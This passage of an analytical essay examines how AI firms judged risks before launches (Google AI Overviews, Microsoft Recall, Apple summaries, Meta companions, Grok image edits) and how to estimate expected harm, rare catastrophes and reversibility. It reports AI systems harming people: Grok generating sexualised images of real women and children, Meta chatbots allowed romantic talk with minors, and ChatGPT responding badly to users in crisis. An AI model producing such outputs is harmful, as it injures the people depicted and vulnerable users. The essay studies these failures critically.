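This is a good defence of missing that one question, but a weaker one of missing the wider problem of answers drawn from satire and sarcastic forum posts. The web has long been full of both, and a tester could have looked for them without guessing the exact query. Google did respond quickly, announcing more than a dozen changes about two weeks after the launch, including limits on satire and on the use of forum posts in answers that could mislead.

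Google also reported that fewer than 1 in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview had led to a violation of its content policies. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so a false answer may not be counted. Google said AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a web page, but gave no accuracy figure for either.

### Microsoft Recall and Apple's news summaries

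Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024 and planned to offer it on new PCs from June 18. The feature takes regular snapshots of the screen so that users can search for anything they have seen. Its main faults were design decisions, so Microsoft could know about them without measuring a failure rate. The company had intended to turn Recall on by default, and Axios reported that Recall stored its records unencrypted in an easily accessible database.

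Outside researchers found security problems in Microsoft's Recall before its release. Someone without administrator access could view the screenshots of any user on a PC, and Recall did little to remove sensitive information, according to *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*, an Ars Technica article. Anyone who shared a computer with someone they had reason to fear would have been at particular risk.

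In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), dated June 7, Microsoft turned Recall off by default and required users to prove their identity before viewing snapshots. It also said it had encrypted the search database, implying it had not done so before. On June 13 it dropped the general launch and sent Recall to volunteer testers first, saying it wanted more feedback and that security was its top priority. That was 24 days after it announced Recall, and ordinary customers had not yet received the feature. The speed with which outsiders found the faults is stronger evidence of what Microsoft knew than the guess by Axios, which found it "hard to imagine" that nobody inside the company had urged caution.

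Apple received its clearest warning after release. Its newest iPhones could use a small AI model to summarize notifications from other apps. In December 2024, the feature turned a BBC alert into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had not shot himself. Willison (2024) noted on December 14 that the feature had also shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested".

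Creative Bloq wrote that such errors "should surely have been detected before launch". Whether that is hindsight depends on how often the errors occurred, which only Apple could measure. If the feature seriously garbled 1 headline in 1,000, a team that read 500 summaries would have had a 39% chance of seeing at least one such error. With 3,000 summaries, which a company of Apple's size could easily have read, the chance rises to 95%.

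The case against Apple is much stronger from mid-December. By then it had examples of the fault and knew that it was harming the people in the false headlines and the news organisations whose logos appeared beside them. Yet it didn't answer the BBC until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. It said at first that the feature was in beta and improving with users' feedback, as Outlook Business reported, and promised to make the role of AI clearer. Meanwhile the feature displayed the false news that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which had not yet been played. This was one of several errors listed in Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

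Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in mid-January, about five weeks after the first complaint. Keeping the feature on during those weeks was also a decision, and Apple made it with better information than it had at launch. Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a standard no firm could meet while its models still hallucinate.

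### Meta's chatbots and Grok's image edits

Meta released AI companions, chatbots with invented personalities, in early 2024. Two years later, New Mexico's attorney general filed messages obtained through discovery that showed some of what Meta's staff had thought at the time. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected in January 2024 to letting adults create romantic companions who were under 18, and Meta's head of global safety agreed. In March two employees discussed "Romance AI chatbots" that minors would be allowed to use, and wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had rejected parental controls. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions.

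These messages concern two dangers and are not a single ignored warning. Sinha objected to childlike characters for adults. According to a February message, Zuckerberg agreed that Meta should block those, along with explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. The March messages are better evidence that Meta knew of a danger to minors who used the product. Meta accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". The filing includes nothing Zuckerberg wrote, so his views come second-hand.

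Meta's written rules are clearer evidence of what a firm knew. In August 2025 Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, revealed a document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. It permitted them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta had described the behavior and the vulnerable group in writing and allowed it, whereas most known failures are things that a firm tries to prevent and sometimes can't. The rules don't show how often such conversations took place, but The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the chatbots flirted or engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers.

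Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called the passages erroneous, and admitted enforcing its policies inconsistently. After Reuters asked about the passages, Meta removed them that August, about 19 months after Sinha's message. Senator Edward Markey had written to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots even earlier, in September 2023. In January 2026 Meta barred teenagers from the companions until it had built a new version. New Mexico later won a $942 million judgment, according to its Department of Justice, in a case that covered much more than chatbots.

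Critics predicted the trouble with Grok's image editing more than four months before it happened. On August 14, 2025, a coalition of 15 groups wrote to US law enforcement about Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting that could produce nudity but didn't yet work on uploaded photographs. Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) warned that xAI could remove this limit at any time and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". The groups addressed the letter to officials, so it is better evidence that the harm was foreseeable than that xAI's managers had read about it.

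xAI and X, the social network it owned, had warnings from their own staff as well. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an article for The Washington Post, reported that safety teams at X had repeatedly told management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters caught known illegal images by matching them against a database, which doesn't work on a newly edited picture. One worker on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone from spring 2025 onwards and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That is one anonymous person's impression, but the rate would be alarming even if the true figure were half as high. For most of that year, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people.

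In December xAI built the editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them and Grok posted the results publicly. Use rose sharply on December 31, after Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women.

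The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, put the total at about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. It based the figure for children on 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000, so chance alone could move that estimate by about a fifth in either direction, though even the low end is above 18,000. Some later accounts have made the claim stronger. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the Center's category included pictures of people in swimwear, some of which may not meet the legal definition.

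On January 8, X limited image creation to paying users. Six days later it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that Grok's app and website still made sexual images in private. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that Reuters reporters tested Grok again and found that the abuse persisted.

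Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He also said that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts produces something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". That defence is hard to reconcile with the worker's estimate that the tool obeyed plain requests nine times in ten, since finding such a flaw would not take a determined attacker. Of the six releases, this one has the strongest evidence of prior knowledge, because people inside and outside the company had described both the failure and its likely victims.

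### When a firm has not looked

A firm can find only the faults it has time to look for. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a later, more capable model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The same report claimed that OpenAI had run its most demanding tests for biological misuse only on older models, and that testers sometimes received an intermediate version, not the one the public would use.

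OpenAI answered that automation had made testing more efficient and that the intermediate versions were almost identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The number of days is a crude measure, since an automated test can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. Some work is harder to speed up, such as training a model on specialist data to see how far its dangerous skills go, or having an expert think of an attack that nobody has automated. The comparison may also be out of date, because OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 to add safety testing.

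A firm that tests for three days can honestly say it didn't know of a fault that three weeks of testing would have exposed. If only actual knowledge counted against firms, they would have a reason to test less. It is fairer to hold them responsible for faults that a reasonable test would have found, and to expect longer tests where the possible harm is worse.

Some executives doubt that more laboratory testing would help. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in February 2023, "You have to get it out and test it with people," according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. His point is fair for the question of how many rocks to eat, which only a large public was likely to ask. It doesn't excuse the faults in Recall, which specialists found before ordinary customers had the product.

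### What a list of failures leaves out

All six releases made the news because something went wrong, so they can't show how often large firms take too much risk. Public lists of incidents have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database, for example, files Bloomberg's article on Bard under an entry about a factual mistake in a promotional video. Such lists leave out the chatbot that Google held back in 2022, and any launch in which reviewers raised the usual objections and nobody got hurt.

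Recall tends to appear on lists of botched launches, although Microsoft changed and delayed it before general release, as critics ask firms to do. If a delay embarrasses a firm as much as an accident would, the firm has less reason to delay next time.

Lists also understate harm that leaves no public trace. People can screenshot a false headline on a phone, but someone who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with their illness. The estimates of Grok's images cover only those it posted on X and exclude any that people made in private.

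To find out how often a firm overrides good warnings, a researcher would need the review files for all its launches in a given period, including the uneventful ones. The firms hold those files, and outside auditors should see them even when nothing has gone wrong. Otherwise, nobody outside the firm can tell whether an ignored warning was exceptional or routine.

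## Estimating how much harm a known failure will cause

A firm that knows its product will sometimes fail still has to estimate how much harm the failures will do, and so does anyone who wants to criticise the firm. The usual method multiplies four numbers:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm × severity

Exposure is the number of people or uses in conditions where the failure can occur, and the failure rate is the share of those uses in which it does occur. Severity is how badly one instance harms those it affects. "Expected" means the average over many imagined repeats of the same release, so the actual harm may be higher or lower.

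The maker of the invented health assistant could have reached its estimate of 100 deaths this way. If each of the 200,000 users on blood thinners asks about a dose five times a year, the assistant answers a million such questions a year. If 1% of the answers are dangerously wrong and 1% of those cause a death, 100 people die. Because the estimate multiplies the two percentages, errors in them multiply too. If the firm knew only that each percentage was between 0.3% and 3%, the estimate could be anywhere from 9 deaths to 900.

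Estimates of exposure usually come from the firm's usage logs, which outsiders can't see, although surveys are a rough substitute. The best evidence for the failure rate is a random sample of real uses checked by hand. No such sample exists before release, so firms rely on tests or on a small first group of users. The chance that a failure causes harm is the hardest number to estimate, because a firm sees the conversation but rarely learns what the user did next. For severity, one can often borrow figures from other fields, such as HSE's value for preventing a death.

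### Suicidal planning and psychosis among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI has published some of these numbers for a grave failure, a bad response to someone in a mental health crisis. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people, with some overlap. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026 but gives no new percentages. If the old percentages still held, the groups would number about 1.35 million and 630,000.

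These estimates measure exposure and don't show that ChatGPT harmed anybody, since people were suicidal before it existed. They are also uncertain, because a system that catches most cases of something rare will also raise false alarms. If 1,000 of a million users are planning suicide, a detector that catches 80% of them flags 800 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, that adds about 700, so the estimate is 0.15% of users when the true share is 0.1%. A detector that missed more people could produce an underestimate. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

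OpenAI also tested an October update to GPT-5 on two sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The update complied with the company's guidelines in 91% of those about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version, and in 92% of those about psychosis and related symptoms, up from 27%. Because the test conversations were difficult, the 9% failure rate on self-harm and suicide can't be taken as the rate in everyday use, so one can't multiply it by 1.2 million and conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people a week. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* treated it as an everyday rate, reporting that ChatGPT doesn't direct people to help 9% of the time.

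The calculation is wrong because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A model that responds well in 9,900 of 10,000 real conversations would score only 27% on a test made from its 100 failures and 37 of its successes, although its failure rate in ordinary use is 1%.

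The 9% figure is not a safe upper limit either, because people in crisis may talk to a chatbot in ways that no test includes. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It later reported more than 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations.

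The formula needs the failure rate in ordinary conversations with people in crisis. OpenAI seems to have an estimate, because it reported that the update had cut unsatisfactory responses about self-harm and suicide by 65%, and calculating a reduction requires a figure for before and after. It published only the reduction, which is compatible with very different amounts of harm:

| Failure rate before the update | Failure rate after a 65% cut | People failed each week, out of 1.2 million |
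|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 84,000 |
| 2% | 0.7% | 8,400 |
| 0.2% | 0.07% | 840 |

The table assumes that each person has one conversation in which a failure could matter. It also leaves out the formula's third number. OpenAI counts any response that doesn't fully comply with its guidelines as a failure, so a failure could be a clumsy sentence or encouragement to die. In the middle row, one suicide attempt for every 1,000 failures would mean about eight attempts a week, and one for every 100,000 would mean about four a year.

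Estimates of the improvement also vary with how it is measured. On the automated psychosis test, undesired responses fell by 89%. OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% in real traffic, and clinicians who compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, found 39% fewer. Those clinicians didn't always agree on what a bad response was; in OpenAI's reviews, experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

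Evidence from 2026 shows more failures but not how often they happen. In October, Common Sense Media found that the version of ChatGPT for teenagers failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The same month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported that parents didn't receive alerts they should have. A parent deciding whether to rely on the alerts needs to know how often they fail to arrive. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists this, and how long an alert takes to arrive, among the things outsiders don't know.

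### Wrong answers in search and news

A wrong answer from a search engine usually does little harm, but search engines give a huge number of answers. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times, using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled. GPT-5 marked the answers, and people checked a small sample of the marking. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the study covered 4,326 searches, and the share of correct answers rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model.

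Many of the correct answers were hard to verify. Oumi found that only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited, and that a third of individual claims had no support in those pages. The newer model was more accurate but made more unsupported claims. An unsupported claim may still be true, and Oumi couldn't see everything Google's model had read, so the other 61% didn't necessarily mislead people.

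Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that on a corrected version, which Google made, Google's models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA results. That addresses the mistakes, but the corrected version takes its questions from the same set, so they still may not resemble what people search for. The questions are also hard. OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 chat model answered only 44% of them correctly.

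TechSpot multiplied roughly 5 trillion Google searches a year by an error rate of one in ten and arrived at more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. This estimate is right only if every search produces an AI overview and ordinary searches are as difficult as SimpleQA questions, but many people use Google to find a website or check the weather. Multiplying OpenAI's 9% by its number of users is the same mistake.

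One could instead guess that one search in five shows an overview and that 2% of those overviews are wrong. Google would then give about 2.3 million wrong answers an hour. If one in 1,000 of them cost somebody $10, the total would be about $200 million a year. Every input except the number of searches is invented, but the calculation shows that small harms can add up to a large one. A single average is also a weak measure, because a wrong answer about a drug can do more damage than thousands about film stars. Google should measure the failure rate for health and money separately.

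The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied AI assistants' answers to news questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

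That figure covers several kinds of fault, including significant problems that the journalists found with sourcing in 31% of answers, accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. Gemini raised the average, since 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. The 20% is a better starting point for estimating how often the assistants were badly wrong about the news.

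The rate also depended on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A test with more questions like the first would have produced a lower average for the same products. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because they compete with the assistants for readers and were partly judging the use of their own journalism.

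The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, and the share of questions refused fell from 3% to 0.5%. The products tested are now more than a year old, so these figures are a poor guide to today's rate. But the problem persists. In August 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models about false claims circulating online, even after it had written about those claims. Because it chose to ask about such claims, its results can't be used to estimate an ordinary failure rate either.

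### When tests find no failures

If a firm tests for a failure *n* times and never sees it, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, provided the tests are independent. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the testers would probably have seen at least one failure.

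After 10,000 tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be close to 3 in 10,000. For a product with 100 million uses a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a firm would need about three million tests with no failures.

The rule works only if the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 20 questions provide little more evidence than 20 tests. Whoever marks the answers must also recognise failures. If a marking system misses half of them, the limit doubles to about 6 in 10,000.

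A test that finds no failures in a random sample of users can also reveal very little about the failure rate for a small group. By OpenAI's estimate, a random sample of 10,000 weekly users would include about 15 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the model responded well to all 15, its failure rate for such people could still be as high as 18%. OpenAI therefore has good reason to build tests entirely out of difficult conversations. Such tests can find faults that a random sample of affordable size would miss, although their scores can't be used directly in the formula.

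### Why incident counts are not rates

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The database doesn't count the uses in which nothing went wrong, so the rise doesn't mean that AI became 55% more dangerous. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, recorded incidents per use fell by about 22%.

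The number of recorded incidents also depends on the database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that gathers incidents automatically, from a wider range of material than the AI Incident Database. AI News reported that the monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025. Totals for past years also change because editors keep adding old cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

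An incident database counts each entry once, whatever its severity. It could reasonably count Grok's millions of sexualised images as one incident, the same as a single embarrassing reply from a chatbot. Our World in Data's examples of incidents include a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering and the use of AI by US prisons to monitor inmates' calls. The prison system may have been working as intended, in which case it wasn't a failure in the sense that matters here.

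A firm's own counts can mislead in the same way. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A rise next quarter could mean that more users were planning violence, that OpenAI had become better at spotting them, or that it had lowered its threshold for contacting the police. The count would be much more useful if OpenAI also published the number of conversations it reviewed and its rule for referring them.

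Incident databases are still good for finding out what can go wrong. A product team that reads them before a release will find failures it hadn't thought of, and will have a harder time claiming later that nobody could have foreseen them.

### What would have happened anyway

An estimate of the harm a product causes should leave out harm that would have happened without it. For a wrong search answer, this means comparing the answer with what the person would otherwise have read. The Decoder pointed out that Oumi's study didn't test whether people would have found better answers among the ordinary search results.

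NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, made such a comparison in 2026. They put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots passed on fewer falsehoods than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. Someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore believe fewer such falsehoods, even though the chatbot still makes mistakes. The test had only 30 questions, all about propaganda, so it can't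 show whether the same is true of medicine or money.

The comparison is much harder to make for a death. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Without a chatbot, she might have told one of them and that person might have got her help, or she might have told nobody. We may be able to tell from her conversations whether ChatGPT responded badly, but not what she would have done without it.

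After lawsuits over a suicide and two shootings, OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). This is relevant but doesn't rule out harm, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and make things worse in the next.

The same uncertainty applies to the people a chatbot may have saved, because their cases don't lead to lawsuits and seldom make the news. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reported on a small survey of 499 US adults with continuing mental health conditions who had used chatbots. Of these adults, 49% had used chatbots for mental health support. Within that group, 90% named accessibility as a leading reason and 70% named affordability. Some of them may have had no other support. The survey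 can't show whether the chatbots helped, and it doesn't represent patients in general because it included only people who had used chatbots.

Suppose that 1,000 people who had discussed suicide with a chatbot killed themselves in a year. If 900 of them would have died without it and the chatbot saved nobody, it caused 100 deaths. If it instead caused 100 deaths and prevented 150 others, it reduced the total by 50. The 1,000 deaths, and the stories behind them, could look the same in both cases. Knowing the net effect would settle whether the risk was too great only for someone who judges by net benefit.

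Researchers could learn more by comparing groups than by studying one death at a time. A firm could give a new safeguard first to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare how the two halves fare. Such a study would need strict privacy protection and cooperation between OpenAI, which holds the conversations, and the hospitals and public authorities that hold the records of what happened to people. If the firm already had good evidence that the safeguard worked, the study would also raise an ethical problem, because it would withhold protection from half the people who needed it. The study would measure only what the safeguard prevents. To measure the effect of the whole chatbot, researchers would need to compare its users with people who don't have a chatbot, and such people are increasingly hard to find.

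### Rare catastrophes

The estimates so far cover events that happen often enough to count. Nobody has ever used AI to start a pandemic, so nobody can measure how often it happens, and a firm can't release a model 10,000 times to see how many releases end in disaster. Yet a possible catastrophe can account for most of the expected harm. If a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, the same as the health assistant's. At one in 10,000, it is 10,000 deaths, and at one in a billion, it is a tenth of a death.

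An honest expert might be unable to choose between those three probabilities. Averaging them doesn't remove the difficulty, because with equal weights the expected toll is about 3,400 deaths, nearly all of it from the highest guess. Analysts can break the disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. For example, someone must attempt an attack, get past the safeguards, receive help they couldn't have found elsewhere, build a working weapon and manage to use it. This shows where more evidence would help, but if each of the five estimates could be three times too high or too low, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction.

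Supporters of expected values argue that a rough number is better than none. A firm that leaves a catastrophe out of its estimate because it can't calculate the probability treats that probability as zero, which is harder to defend than one in a million. Writing a number down also lets other people challenge it. Without numbers, people tend to lump together everything that sounds very unlikely, though a chance of 1 in 10,000 justifies a thousand times as much spending on prevention as a chance of 1 in 10 million.

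Critics reply that multiplying by an estimated probability makes a guess look like a measurement. Whoever chooses the probability effectively decides the conclusion, and at a firm that wants to release its product, that person has a reason to choose a low probability.

The method can also let an almost baseless fear outweigh everything that is well understood, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If a critic claims that a release has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending humanity, and so preventing a quadrillion future people from being born, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, ten times the health assistant's toll. A supporter can cancel this out by claiming an equal chance that the model saves humanity, even though neither person has offered any evidence about the model.

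Another objection supports more caution. An insurer can rely on averages because thousands of policies without claims make up for one large loss, but humanity couldn't recover from extinction. Someone may therefore reasonably refuse a small chance of extinction even when the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm, just as they may refuse a bet that is favourable on average but could leave them destitute.

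An assessor can sometimes work backwards from the decision. Suppose that a three-month delay would lead to 500 deaths that the model's benefits would have prevented, and that the feared catastrophe would kill 100 million people. Waiting saves lives on average if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 200,000. The assessor then only has to judge whether the extra testing could plausibly reduce the chance by that much, which doesn't require knowing the exact probability. The answer is probably no for a model that gives no useful help at any step of an attack. But if tests show that a model can help a novice through several steps, it would be hard to argue that three months of work on safeguards couldn't make that much difference.

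Expected values are more reliable for choosing between safeguards than for approving a release, because approval requires knowing roughly how large the risk is. If two safeguards cost the same and one halves the risk while the other cuts it by a third, a firm should choose the first, whatever the size of the risk.

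## Judging whether a release can be undone, and how fast to expand it

Estimates of harm can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a firm often finds out only after people have started using the product. How much the mistake matters depends on how many people are using the product by then, and on how fully, how quickly and at what cost the firm can undo the release and its effects.

### What a firm can and can't take back

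A firm can usually undo the release of a hosted model by switching users back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in 2025. It can't do this after releasing a model's weights openly. A hosted model becomes just as hard to recall if someone steals its weights, so a firm that relies on being able to withdraw a model needs good security.

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done. People had already read the false headlines when Apple suspended its news summaries, though a correction could repair much of that damage. xAI could restrict Grok's image editing but couldn't recall pictures that people had saved. Conger and colleagues' estimate implies that each day xAI took to act added at least 200,000 sexualised images of women. Deaths can't be reversed, and a single use of a model might be enough to cause some catastrophes. If a hosted model gives one person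 the missing step for a biological weapon, withdrawing the model the next day achieves little.

Social effects can be even harder to reverse. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives the example of secondary schools that adopt chatbots and might be unable to give them up even after it became clear that they harmed learning. By then, teachers may have redesigned their courses around the chatbots, and some pupils may never have learned to write an essay alone. If one firm withdrew its chatbot, those pupils could use another.

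Withdrawal also gets harder as use grows, so a firm's claim that it can always withdraw a product becomes less accurate after release. Suppose a hospital starts using an AI assistant to answer patients' calls. In the first week it can switch the assistant off and give the phones back to the nurses. Two years later it may have dismissed those nurses, and calls would go unanswered until it hired new ones. Because withdrawal would then cause harm, a fault that justified it in the first week might no longer do so. The firm selling the assistant would also lose more revenue and anger more customers by withdrawing it then.

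Developers can become dependent on a technology too. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, warns that by the time a harm appears, developers may have taken one design so far that they can't easily switch to a safer one. He cites research on nuclear power, where early choices followed military criteria rather than safety or efficiency and were later hard to change. He proposes funding alternative designs early, even while one design dominates the market.

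### Option value

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied decisions that can't be undone, such as building a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who spare the forest can still build the road next year, but if they build it and then learn that the forest was worth more, they can't bring the forest back. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they aren't averse to risk.

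In the same year, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea of quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is a more precise version of option value, because waiting has quasi-option value only if people expect to learn something before they have to decide.

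A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a product has a 0.8 probability of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 10 to society, say in millions of dollars, in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, it costs 30 in each. One period of full release is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the firm learns the truth before the second period and can still choose whether to offer the product, it will do so only if the product is safe, so that period is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

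| Decision in the first period | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release that the firm can never withdraw | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Full release that reveals the truth and that the firm can withdraw after one period | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Trial with 10% of users that reveals the truth | 0.2 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Waiting, if time alone reveals the truth | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Waiting, if time reveals nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

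Information raises the value of waiting from 2 to 8, so the quasi-option value is 6. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing this with the net advantage of waiting, which here is 4, the value of waiting (8) minus the value of irreversible release (4). If a safe product were worth 20 a period, irreversible release would be worth 20 in total and waiting only 16. The net advantage of waiting would then be −4, and the firm should release at once, even though the quasi-option value would still be 6. Arrow and Fisher argued that irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, which one then weighs against the costs as usual, so an irreversible action can still be justified.

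The best choice in the table is full release with the power to withdraw, because users benefit immediately and the firm learns from them. This is the defenders' case in its simplest form, and it holds only if withdrawal is likely to work. Suppose withdrawal works two times in three, and when it fails, everyone who has the product keeps using it. Full release, a trial with the same chance of successful withdrawal, and waiting for the truth to emerge over time are then all worth 8. If withdrawal is less reliable than that, full release is the worst of the three.

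The ranking also depends on the chance of danger. If that chance is 30% instead of 20%, the first period of full release loses 2 on average. Full release with reliable withdrawal is then worth 5, the trial is worth 6.8, and waiting is worth 7 if it reveals whether the danger is real. Reversibility still helps but no longer makes full release the best choice.

The first two rows also suggest that a firm planning to release open weights should host the model for one period, then publish the weights only if the model proves safe. Publishing at once gives up 6 compared with hosting first. Waiting keeps most of the advantage of both hosting and publishing, though researchers and small companies get the files one period later.

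### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The trial in the table is worth 8.2 only because it is certain to reveal whether the product is dangerous. If it exposes a dangerous product with probability *q*, and the firm goes ahead whenever the trial finds nothing, its value is 2.2 + 6*q*. A trial with 10% of users will almost certainly expose a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000. But if the danger is an attack that only one user in the world would attempt, that user has only a 10% chance of being in the trial. The trial is then worth 2.8, less than irreversible full release.

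Fisher and Hanemann discuss two examples of how people learn about such dangers. A company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea off California, but biologists can study a forest for medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. The case for some development is stronger when only development can provide the information. Fisher and Hanemann thought the forest example was more typical of environmental harm, because research could usually settle the question without development.

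Only a large public would find some of generative AI's faults, like Google's answer about eating rocks, but specialists can find others first, like Recall's. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes a 2025 interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn", which is true only of the first kind of fault.

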